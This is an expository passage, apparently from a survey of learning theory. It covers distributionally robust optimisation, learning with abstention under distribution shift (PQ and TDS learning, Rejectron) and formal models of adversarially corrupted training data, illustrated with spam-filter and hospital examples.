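The worst 20% contains all of the smaller group and an equal amount of the larger one, so its average loss is 0.30. For the χ² ball, the increase over the average loss is √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the loss, which here is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that small f-divergence balls generally act like a penalty on the variance of the loss.

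Reweighting and moving probability mass describe different kinds of shift. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, each image moves a short way, so the Wasserstein distance is small. But if none of the brighter images could have occurred before, no f-divergence ball contains the new distribution. If a hospital starts to treat more patients of a rare but familiar type, a modest reweighting describes the shift exactly, but the Wasserstein distance may be large because those patients are very different from the rest.

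### How robust risk becomes a case of DRO

An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits the average distance moved, or the average of some power of it, so the adversary can move a few points a long way. For many linear classifiers, training against this adversary has the same effect as penalizing the size of the weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. For squared loss, an adversary with a budget r on the average distance can make the expected loss arbitrarily large. It moves a fraction r/Δ of the data by a distance Δ. The loss on those points grows like Δ², so the expected loss grows like rΔ. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) therefore considers only budgets on the squared distance or on higher powers.

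The ∞-Wasserstein distance limits the longest move instead of the average. Q lies within distance r of P if some plan turns P into Q without moving any point further than r, leaving aside points with total probability zero. Suppose that labels must stay the same. The worst case over this ball is then exactly the robust risk:

1. Take any Q in the ball. Each of its points started at some x within distance r, so its loss is at most the highest loss in the ball of radius r around x.
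2. Averaging over all points, the expected loss under Q is at most the expected worst loss around a random x.
3. Now let ψ(x) be a point with the highest loss within r of x, and move every x to ψ(x). No point has moved further than r, so the resulting distribution is in the set, and its expected loss equals the limit in step 2.

Therefore

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|z-x\|\le r}\ell(h(z),y)\Big].$$

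If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is the robust risk for a norm ball. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equation under technical conditions that ensure a worst point exists. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states it for classifiers. This robust risk uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) makes explicit, because each point keeps its original label when it moves.

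The choice of distance changes the toy spam filter's robust risk. With a cutoff of 1 and at most two edits to each message, the risk is 0.2. If the spammer may instead make an average of two edits per message, there are 20 edits to share among the ten messages. Getting all four spam messages through takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 14 edits, so the risk rises to 0.4. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that, in general, a limit on the average is at least as demanding for the learner as the same limit on every point.

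Adversarial examples and distribution shift therefore have the same mathematical form but different uncertainty sets. A distribution with a lower rate of pneumonia lies outside every ∞-Wasserstein ball with fixed labels, however large its radius, because perturbing X-rays does not change how many patients are ill. Adversarial training solves a DRO problem over such a ball, so it does not account for the shift that the hospital faces.

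Some sets combine both kinds of change. Kuhn and colleagues analyse one, the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which the adversary can move every point by up to r and replace a fraction r of the data with anything. The worst-case loss is r times the highest possible loss, plus (1 − r) times the average robust loss on the hardest 1 − r of the data. Blanchet and colleagues describe a framework that penalises the adversary separately for moving points and for changing their weights.

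### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

DRO with f-divergences does not always defend against shift, because it can favour the same classifiers as ordinary risk minimization. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that when the loss counts errors, the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary risk, except that classifiers tie once their worst-case risk reaches 1.

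This is because every example has a loss of either 0 or 1. The adversary shifts weight from correct examples to errors, and how much it can shift depends only on the total share of errors, not on where they occur. Two filters on data split into groups of 90% and 10% illustrate this.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the larger group | 10% | 15% |
| Errors in the smaller group | 50% | 15% |
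| Errors overall | 14% | 15% |
| Worst case, χ² ball with δ = 0.02 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Worst 20% of the data | 70% | 75% |
| Worst group | 50% | 15% |

Only the last row favours filter B. Filter A's error rate on the worst 20% of the data is now 70%, whereas the earlier example with the same two groups gave a loss of 0.30. The figure is higher because the losses within a group are no longer all the same, so the adversary can pick out the individual errors, which make up 14 of the 20 percentage points.

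Learners usually train on a smooth surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of counting errors. Hu and colleagues show that this does not avoid the problem. If the learner can choose any function and knows the training distribution exactly, then for a broad family of surrogates, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a limited class of functions, a solution of DRO for two-class problems is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more. The classifier then becomes more sensitive to outliers, but its error rate does not become more robust to shift. In regression, where the same loss applies in training and in use, a steeper loss can protect against shift, though outliers remain a danger.

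They attribute the problem to the adversary having too much freedom. It can single out every mislabelled or ambiguous example, while a real population change affects whole groups at a time. Michel argues more broadly that sets defined only by a divergence tend to include distributions that are extremely hard to learn or that look like no real shift, and that such sets often cannot even enforce covariate shift.

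### Known groups and natural shifts

Groups restrict the adversary to changes that someone considers plausible. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested this on data sets including Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. A classifier can do well on average by using the background but fail on water birds shown on land.

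Group DRO alone was not enough for large networks, which can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the loss on the worst group hardly differs from the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added stronger regularisation or stopped training early, and accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task. The method requires a group label for each training example, and someone must decide in advance which groups matter.

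Two larger comparisons were less encouraging. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that occur in practice. On its task of finding tumours in tissue slides, ordinary training reached about 93% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and about 70% at a new one. The methods for distribution shift tested on WILDS did not close such gaps. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trains models on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and tests them on one held out of training. With every method tuned equally carefully, none beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

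Newer work covers more kinds of shift and finds no method that is best in general. Hanselle and colleagues put group DRO, Wasserstein DRO and several forms of data augmentation in one framework, and often got better results by combining methods than by using the best single one. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 29 data sets, including Waterbirds, several from WILDS and the usual leave-one-domain-out collections, to test instead whether a method can predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. The domain-adaptation bound cannot be used to predict this accuracy unless λ is known.

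### Replies to the charge of pessimism

One reply is to put more structure into the set, most simply by using groups. Blanchet and colleagues list other kinds of structure, such as known correlations in the data and facts about where the model will be used. Michel proposes training a second model to act as the adversary, so that the set contains only distributions that this model can represent. All of these approaches depend on choosing the right structure. For example, if the groups in group DRO are defined only by land and water backgrounds, the learner has no protection against a new camera.

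Another response is to stop optimising for the worst case. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats environments such as hospitals as random draws and minimises a quantile of the risk across them. Suppose a model has an error rate of at most 12% at 19 hospitals and 40% at the twentieth, where the scanner was faulty. The worst case is 40%, but a learner trained to perform well at 95% of hospitals can ignore the one with the faulty scanner. This applies the idea of probabilistic robustness to environments instead of points in a ball. The method requires data from many environments, and future environments must resemble them. It also gives no protection to patients at the twentieth hospital.

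Robust satisficing changes the form of the guarantee. The user sets an acceptable loss τ for the training distribution, and the learner looks for the predictor with the smallest k such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\cdot W(Q,P)\quad\text{for every } Q.$$

The loss may rise as Q moves away, but at most in proportion to the distance. No radius limits which shifts are considered. A higher τ usually allows a smaller k.

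In August 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared the approaches by their excess loss on the actual target. Most earlier theory bounded either the loss without any shift or the worst loss over the whole set, so a larger radius could only make the bounds worse. In the new bounds, a larger radius also has a benefit. Let w be the 1-Wasserstein distance between source and target, and L a limit on how fast the loss can change as a data point moves. The part of each bound that depends on the shift is

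- Lw for ERM,
- L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the uncertainty set, for DRO,
- kw for robust satisficing, where k is smaller than L.

Take L = 1, a DRO radius of 0.2 and k = 0.5.

| Actual shift w | ERM | DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

DRO does better if the radius is about right, and robust satisficing does better if the shift turns out much larger than expected. Both also incur a penalty, not shown in the table, that grows with the radius for DRO and with τ for robust satisficing, so ERM can still do better than either when the shift is small. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they set the radius and τ from the same partial information. DRO has the better bound if the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while robust satisficing can have the better bound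 if the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, but simulations of a stocking problem with two products agreed with them. In a larger problem, a company had to place stock in a network before demand rose by an uncertain amount. Robust satisficing cost less than DRO when early orders were cheap and the forecast was far too low. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the forecast was too high. Both methods still require some knowledge of the shift. Without any, reliable prediction on every input is generally impossible, so a learner needs the option to abstain.

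### Whether adversarial training helps with natural shift

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make models less robust to other distribution shifts, even though robust risk is a form of DRO. Training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations made models rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the label in training but not necessarily elsewhere, like the background in Waterbirds. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations had this effect if the spurious features had a larger scale than the others.

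Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a simple model to work out when the harm occurs. Each input has a core feature, which always matches the label apart from noise, and a spurious feature, which matches it with probability ζ. They train a linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature carries no information about the label at test time.

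| Training data | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate spurious correlation | Mostly lower test accuracy | Often raise it |
| Strong correlation, core feature easier to learn | Mostly lower it | Can raise it |
| Strong correlation, spurious feature easier to learn | Lower it | Lower it |

A simple calculation suggests why it matters which feature is easier. An ℓ∞ perturbation can move both features by the same amount. If the class averages lie at distances of 2 and 1 from the boundary, moving each 0.5 closer reduces the distances to 1.5 and 0.5, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3. The second classifier would then tend to rely more on the stronger feature, which helps if that is the core feature and hurts if it is the background.

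The pattern also appeared when Wang and colleagues perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. All their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and they note that it is hard to measure how easily a model can learn each feature in real images. A hospital therefore cannot yet use this result to predict whether adversarial training would make its pneumonia detector more or less reliable at another hospital, and would have to test the detector on labelled X-rays from there.

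## Unlimited shift, with the right to abstain

Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1 and every test input between 2 and 3. Each rule in the hypothesis class H labels one interval + and everything else −, and the interval may be empty. If all the training labels are −, the rules "never +" and "+ from 2 to 3" both fit them perfectly. These rules disagree on every test input, so any predictor's error rates under the two rules add up to 100%. More training data from the same range would not help. A learner that must always answer therefore has no useful guarantee on an arbitrary test distribution, even though intervals have a VC dimension of only 2.

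A learner that may abstain can avoid these errors, but the definition must also limit how often it abstains.

### Answering only when certain

The most cautious learner answers only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. If H contains the true rule, this learner is never wrong when it answers. Suppose the training inputs labelled + run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the nearest inputs labelled − are 0.39 and 0.61. The learner then abstains only between 0.39 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.61. It can label every input from 2 to 3 as − with certainty, so it makes no errors and never abstains even if all the test inputs come from that range.

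*Reliable Learning in Challenging Environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with perturbations. Its robustly-reliable learner returns a label and a radius, and guarantees that the label is correct if an attacker has moved the input by no more than that radius. For the input 0.7, it could return the label − with a radius of just under 0.09, because every point that close to 0.7 is certain to be −.

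A learner that predicts only when it is certain often has to abstain too much. If 1,000 training inputs are all negative, a short positive interval could still fit between any two neighbours, so the learner has to abstain on practically every new input, even without any shift. Kivinen showed in 1990 that learning rectangles with no errors and few abstentions can take exponentially many examples, even when the training and test distributions are the same.

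### PQ learning

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a few errors and gives the learner a set of unlabelled test inputs. In the example with 1,000 negative inputs, the learner can use this set to find the gaps that contain many test inputs. If 5% of the test inputs fall in one gap, the learner can abstain there and answer − in the others. An attacker who has found one error and repeats it puts many test inputs in the same gap.

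Their model is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a predictor h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Let f be the true rule. The model measures

$$\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S],\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S].$$

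A PQ learner must keep the sum of these at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in H. Since f stays the same in training and in use, the model covers covariate shift of any size but not concept shift.

The definition limits abstentions on P because no learner can guarantee few abstentions on Q. For example, if all test inputs lie between 2 and 3 and all training labels are −, the learner should abstain on nearly all the test inputs. The abstention rate on Q is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

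### Rejectron

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, needs only ERM.

1. Run ERM on the training data to get h, and let S contain every input.
2. Search H for a rule c that agrees with h on all training inputs but disagrees with it on as many test inputs in S as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, remove from S every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
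4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on S.

Step 2 runs ERM on an artificial data set. If there are n training inputs, the data set contains n + 1 copies of each, labelled by h, and one copy of each test input still in S, with the label opposite to h's. Disagreeing with h on a training input therefore counts as n + 1 errors, which keeps ERM from choosing a classifier that does so. Every round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

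The true rule f is always a candidate for c, because f and h both fit the training labels. If h were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs in S, the search would find f, or a rule that disagrees with h even more often, and Rejectron would continue. Few errors therefore remain when it stops. It also never rejects a training input, so, by a standard generalisation argument, it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

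With n training and n test inputs, both rates are about √(d/n) at the best balance, up to a logarithmic factor. For intervals with n = 100,000, each rate is at most 2.7% with 99% probability. Ordinary learning has a much smaller error, of order d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes.

In exchange, the guarantee holds against an attacker with no perturbation limit. The attacker may study the training data, h and the algorithm, and then replace any number of test inputs with anything. Errors make up at most 2.7% of the test set, and rejections of inputs the attacker didn't change also make up at most 2.7%. The learner chooses S after the attack, an advantage it doesn't have under robust risk.

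The guarantee weakens if no rule in H is perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted it 3,000 times, changing a single pixel slightly each time. The defence, a very simple relative of Rejectron, trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever looks like a test input. It rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on both sets.

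SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the capitals but 77% on the repeated errors. Any method that fixes S before seeing the test inputs has this weakness, because the attacker needs only one accepted error to repeat. The experiment was easy for the defence, though, since thousands of nearly identical images are simple to spot.

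### TDS learning

ERM can take too long to compute even for simple classes, and Rejectron depends on it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for fast algorithms by letting the learner make a single decision about the whole test set. A TDS learner gets the same data as a PQ learner and either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a predictor. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

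- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the predictor's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The interval example shows how the two models differ. Let ε be 1%, and suppose there are plenty of data.

| Training labels | Test inputs | Rejectron | TDS learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All − | Same distribution as in training | Answers − almost everywhere | Accepts |
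| All − | 95% as in training, 5% from 2 to 3 | Answers − on the 95%, abstains on the 5% | Rejects everything |
| All − | All from 2 to 3 | Abstains on all | Rejects everything |
| + from 0.4 to 0.6, otherwise − | All from 2 to 3 | Answers − on all | May accept |

In the second row, a TDS learner cannot safely accept. If it did, its error rates under "never +" and "+ from 2 to 3" would add up to at least 5%, so one of them would be at least 2.5%. In the last row, the definition allows the learner to accept but does not require it to.

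Klivans and colleagues use two kinds of test. One finds the region where rules that fit the training data still disagree, and accepts if few test inputs fall there. The other compares the moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, of the training and test inputs. If the moments match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the predictor. This works when two low-degree polynomials enclose the true rule closely from above and below. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching moments keep its average about the same on both distributions.

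A learner that combines the two tests can learn halfspaces (linear classifiers) when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, whatever the test distribution is. With p coordinates, its running time is p raised to a power of order log(1/ε). For some other classes, certifying the result takes far longer than learning. An ordinary learner can learn convex sets under a Gaussian in time of about 2 to the power √p, but any TDS learner needs time exponential in p.

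### Turning one rejection into many decisions

An efficient PQ learner gives an efficient TDS learner, which accepts if the PQ learner abstains on only a few test inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved that, for learners that work with every training distribution, an efficient TDS learner also gives an efficient PQ learner. This holds even though the TDS learner's problem seems easier, because it never has to decide which inputs are suspicious.

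If the TDS learner accepts, its predictor can answer everywhere. If it rejects, the rejection contains information about single inputs. For example, a learner that uses 1,000 test inputs might accept 99% of the time when they come from the training distribution but only 49% of the time when they come from the test distribution. Replacing draws from the training distribution with draws from the test distribution, one at a time, lowers the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points in total, so at least one of the 1,000 replacements lowers it by 0.05 points or more. With the other 999 inputs fixed, the learner becomes a test of one input that distinguishes the two distributions slightly better than chance.

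Boosting can combine many such weak tests into a strong one, but the standard method reweights the data, which causes trouble here. The TDS learner may accept the reweighted data, and its predictor is then accurate only for the reweighted distribution. The 2026 algorithm divides the input space into regions instead, and runs the TDS learner afresh on the training and test inputs in each region. It keeps using weak tests to send inputs to further regions until each region is of one of these kinds:

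| Region | What the PQ learner does there |
|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Answers with the predictor for that region |
| Nearly all inputs come from the test distribution | Abstains |
| Nearly all inputs come from the training distribution | Gives any label, since few test inputs fall there |

The PQ learner rarely abstains on the training distribution, and the arbitrary labels cause few errors on the test distribution. Its abstention and error rates are both of order ε, and it calls the TDS learner a polynomial number of times.

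### Halfspaces, and how queries help

The equivalence implies that TDS learning is computationally hard for halfspaces when the training distribution can be anything, because Kalai and Kanade had already shown this for PQ learning. A fast TDS learner for halfspaces would also give a fast way to learn intersections of many halfspaces, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two in the ordinary sense. Assumptions such as Gaussian training inputs therefore seem necessary for fast algorithms. These results concern computing time, so Rejectron's bounds on the number of examples still hold.

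Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner query the label of any input before it receives the test set. In one dimension, a halfspace is a cutoff. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and have the label −, and the cutoff is somewhere below 1,000. The learner can locate the cutoff to within 0.001 in 20 queries by querying the midpoint of the remaining range each time. It then abstains only very close to the cutoff.

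With more coordinates, the learner queries random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label (1 or −1) and takes the average. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, this average is approximately perpendicular to the boundary. The learner answers only for inputs well away from the estimated boundary. If too many training inputs lie near it, the algorithm stretches the space to move a sizeable fraction of them away, and repeats the procedure on the inputs still unlabelled. This takes polynomial time for any training and test distributions. It also requires someone who can label arbitrary points, which may be impossible when a random point is an image with no recognizable content.

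### A benchmark for imperfect rules

When no rule in H is perfect, domain-adaptation bounds include the joint error λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule in H achieves. The usual agnostic version of TDS learning allows a test error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in H. If opt is 10% and the training and test distributions are the same, λ is 20%, so the learner may be wrong 30% of the time, ignoring ε, while an ordinary agnostic learner would be within ε of 10%.

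In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a replacement for this standard. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(H,h)=\sup_{f\in H}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)]-\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\ne y]\Big).$$

If SMAE is small, h disagrees with each rule on the test inputs at most slightly more often than that rule is wrong on the training data. Let f\* be the rule that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f\* plus the rate at which h and f\* disagree on test inputs, and that rate is at most the training error of f\* plus SMAE. The test error of h is therefore at most λ + SMAE, without the term opt. In the example, the limit on test error falls from 30% to 20%, plus ε.

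A learner can estimate SMAE without test labels. In the opening example, with all training labels −, the predictor "never +" has an SMAE of 100%, because "+ from 2 to 3" has no training error and disagrees with it on every test input. The benchmark does not detect a change in the labels themselves. In the earlier company and hospital example, the pills rule has an SMAE of zero even if it mislabels 30% of the hospital's mail, an error that is part of λ.

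Stavropoulos redefines agnostic TDS learning so that the learner must either reject or return a predictor with an SMAE of at most ε. The predictor may need to randomise its answers. The known algorithms carry over to this definition. The known lower bounds for ordinary agnostic learning also carry over, because a fast learner under the new definition would give a fast ordinary agnostic learner.

### One input at a time

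A spam filter has to classify each email before it sees the ones that follow. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this setting with inputs that arrive over T rounds. Each input is either drawn at random from a fixed distribution or injected by an adversary, who can choose any input, and the learner is never told which. The learner answers or abstains, and then sees the correct label, which always follows one rule in H. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on inputs drawn from the distribution.

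Filters with a real-valued cutoff have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner that must always answer has no limit on its mistakes. If the learner may abstain and the genuine distribution is known, it can make only a few mistakes. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that is easy to follow for cutoffs.

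The learner tracks the gap between the highest score known to be legitimate and the lowest known to be spam. If m is the probability that a genuine message falls in the gap, the potential is Φ = 1 + βm, where the learner chooses β. When a message lands in the gap, either label would shrink the gap and so reduce Φ. The learner abstains if Φ would stay above three quarters of its current value under both labels. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave Φ larger.

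A mistake therefore lowers Φ by at least a quarter. Since Φ starts at 1 + β or less and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The two possible new values of Φ add up to at most 2 + βm, so both can exceed ¾(1 + βm) only if m is below 1/β. The learner therefore abstains only when genuine messages rarely fall in the gap. With T = β = 10,000, it makes at most 32 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one genuine message on average, however many messages the adversary injects. For a class of VC dimension d, the mistake limit is d times as large, and the learner abstains on at most two genuine inputs on average. The 2023 bound grew with d².

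The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the genuine distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the expected number of errors can then be of order √T, even when d = 1. In their example, the inputs are nodes of a tree, and the true rule labels a node + only if it lies on one hidden path from the root. With T = 10,000, the adversary divides the rounds into 100 blocks. In each block, inputs are drawn at random from 100 children of one node on the path, and only one of those children is +. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, and the other 99 are imitations that look just like it.

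If the learner abstains, it has a 1% chance of abstaining on a genuine input. If it answers −, it has a 1% chance of making a mistake until the positive child has appeared, which never happens in more than a third of blocks. Either choice leads to at least about 0.0037 errors per round on average, or 37 in total. A learner that knew the genuine distribution would recognise that distribution's block and could abstain in all the others without error.

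*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Its errors grow like T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for T = 10,000 before constants and other factors. By November, Blanchard and colleagues had reduced this to √(dT), which is 100 for d = 1 and the same T, and proved that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In general, both results assume that the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. They cover an adversary that reacts to the learner's answers only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

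In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) also lets the adversary choose the labels. The method encloses the rules in H between pairs of functions, one below and one above. Each pair predicts a label where its two functions agree and abstains where they differ. The learner follows a random pair and lowers the chance of picking any pair that has predicted wrongly. For linear classifiers and certain neural networks, mistakes beyond those of the best rule and abstentions on genuine inputs both grow roughly like T^(2/3), even against an adaptive adversary.

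### The cost of refusing

All these models assign no penalty to some abstentions, but whether an abstention does harm in practice depends on what happens after it. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. If it abstains, it waits, as it would have without the predictor. Goel and colleagues mention a self-driving car that hands control to the driver, which is safe only if the driver is ready. Kalai and Kanade study a variant of PQ learning in which every abstention has a fixed penalty.

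Abstentions may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data and 20% of the people who use the system. A PQ learner allowed to abstain on 1% of the training distribution may refuse everyone in the group, which is a fifth of all users. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about unequal abstention and advise against PQ learning when developers could collect more representative data. Their example is systems that classify gender from photographs and do badly on dark-skinned faces.

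An attacker may want refusals, for instance to block a competitor's messages. PQ learning offers some protection, because strange inputs in the test set cannot make the learner refuse many of the inputs the attacker left alone. The sequential bounds give similar protection. But an attacker who can alter other people's inputs can still get those inputs refused. TDS learning is more vulnerable, since the 5% of strange inputs in the interval example made the learner reject the whole test set.

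None of the three models includes the work of handling refused inputs. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 genuine messages a day and sends the ones it is unsure about to a person. If an attacker adds 10,000 strange messages, the filter may still refuse only ten genuine ones, but the person now has to find those ten among the 10,000 strange ones. Limiting how many messages each sender can submit would help more than a better rule for abstaining.

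## Adversaries who corrupt the training data

The guarantees so far assume clean training data. This assumption fails for a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, because spammers write some of that mail. A definition of robustness to corrupted training data has to state how the adversary may corrupt the sample, how much of it the adversary may corrupt, and whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it.

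### Five corruption models

Suppose a filter learns from 100 messages and the corruption rate η is 10%. In the clean mail, 8% of messages mention pills, and all of these are spam. The adversary wants the filter to let such messages through. The last two columns show how many pill messages of each label the learner would typically see after the attack.

| Model | What the adversary may do | Marked spam | Marked legitimate |
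|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Huber) contamination | Add 10 messages to 90 clean ones | 7 | 10 |
| Subtractive contamination | Delete 10 of the 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agnostic label noise | Change 10 labels, but no message text | 0 | 8 |
| Malicious noise | Replace a random subset of about 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Nasty noise | Choose any 10 and replace them | 0 | 10 |

Under malicious noise, the adversary has an independent 10% chance of controlling each message, and knows the earlier messages but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which messages to replace. Nasty noise can therefore remove the genuine evidence altogether, whereas additive and malicious noise leave most of it in place, so the learner sees contradictory pill messages and can tell that something is wrong.

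This difference affects the lowest error that a learner can guarantee. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, cite older results that put this error at η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise, where η is the noise rate and the learner's predictions are deterministic. When η is 10%, these are 11.1% and 20%.

To see where the 20% comes from, suppose copies of one message make up 20% of all mail and the learner doesn't know whether the message is spam. The adversary changes the label on half of the copies. The sample then looks the same whether the message is spam or not, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Under malicious noise, the adversary has to balance the genuine copies by adding copies with the opposite label. Ten added copies can balance ten genuine ones among 90 clean messages, or 11.1% of the clean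 mail.

For a class of finite VC dimension, a learner with unlimited computing time can reach an error of order η under either model by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors.

### A cost function and a budget

Each type of corruption comes in two versions. A sample-oblivious adversary changes the distribution before the sample is drawn, while a sample-adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. The distinction hardly matters in the pill example, since the adversary doesn't need to see the sample to decide to delete every message that mentions pills.

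Blanc and Valiant (2026, first appeared in 2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe both versions with a single cost function. Let ρ(x, x′) be the cost of changing a data point x into x′, where leaving a point alone costs nothing. The sample-adaptive adversary may turn a sample S of n points into any S′ with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho(S_i,S_i')\le 1.$$

The sample-oblivious adversary may replace the distribution D with any D′ whose draws x′ can be paired with draws x from D so that

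$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,x')]\le 1.$$

The learner then receives independent draws from D′. The constraint on D′ limits transport cost, like the Wasserstein balls of distributionally robust optimisation, but it applies to the training distribution.

The cost function determines the type of corruption:

- For nasty noise, every change costs 1/η. At a rate of 10%, that is 10 per change, so a total budget of 100 for 100 points pays for ten changes.
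- For label noise, changing a label costs 1/η and changing an input costs infinity.
- For subtractive contamination, replacing a point with a blank costs 1/η and any other change costs infinity.
- For additive contamination, a share η of the points start out blank. Filling a blank is free and any other change costs infinity.

Malicious noise falls between the oblivious and adaptive versions of additive contamination, because the adversary sees only part of the sample before choosing each corrupted point.

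### How subsampling blunts the adversary's knowledge

Some algorithms are vulnerable only to an adversary who sees the sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe an algorithm that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adversary who sees the tosses can make the algorithm accept by changing at most 50 of them, or make it reject by changing one. An adversary who can only bias the coin slightly beforehand has almost no influence, because the algorithm still accepts about 1% of the time.

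The remedy is to collect a much larger sample, let the adversary corrupt it, and run the algorithm on a small random subsample. The adversary can still set the number of heads in the large sample, but not in the subsample, because it is drawn after the corruption. The 2021 paper proved that this works for additive contamination and conjectured that it works for every reasonable type of corruption.

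Blanc and Valiant proved the general result. Let A be any algorithm that uses n examples, and let k be the number of values that the adversary can give each data point, counting its original value. Draw

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln k)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

examples and run A on n of them, chosen at random without replacement. Take any yes-or-no test of the output, such as "is the error above 5%?". The highest probability of a "yes" that a sample-adaptive adversary can bring about against the subsampled algorithm is within ε of what a sample-oblivious adversary can bring about against A itself.

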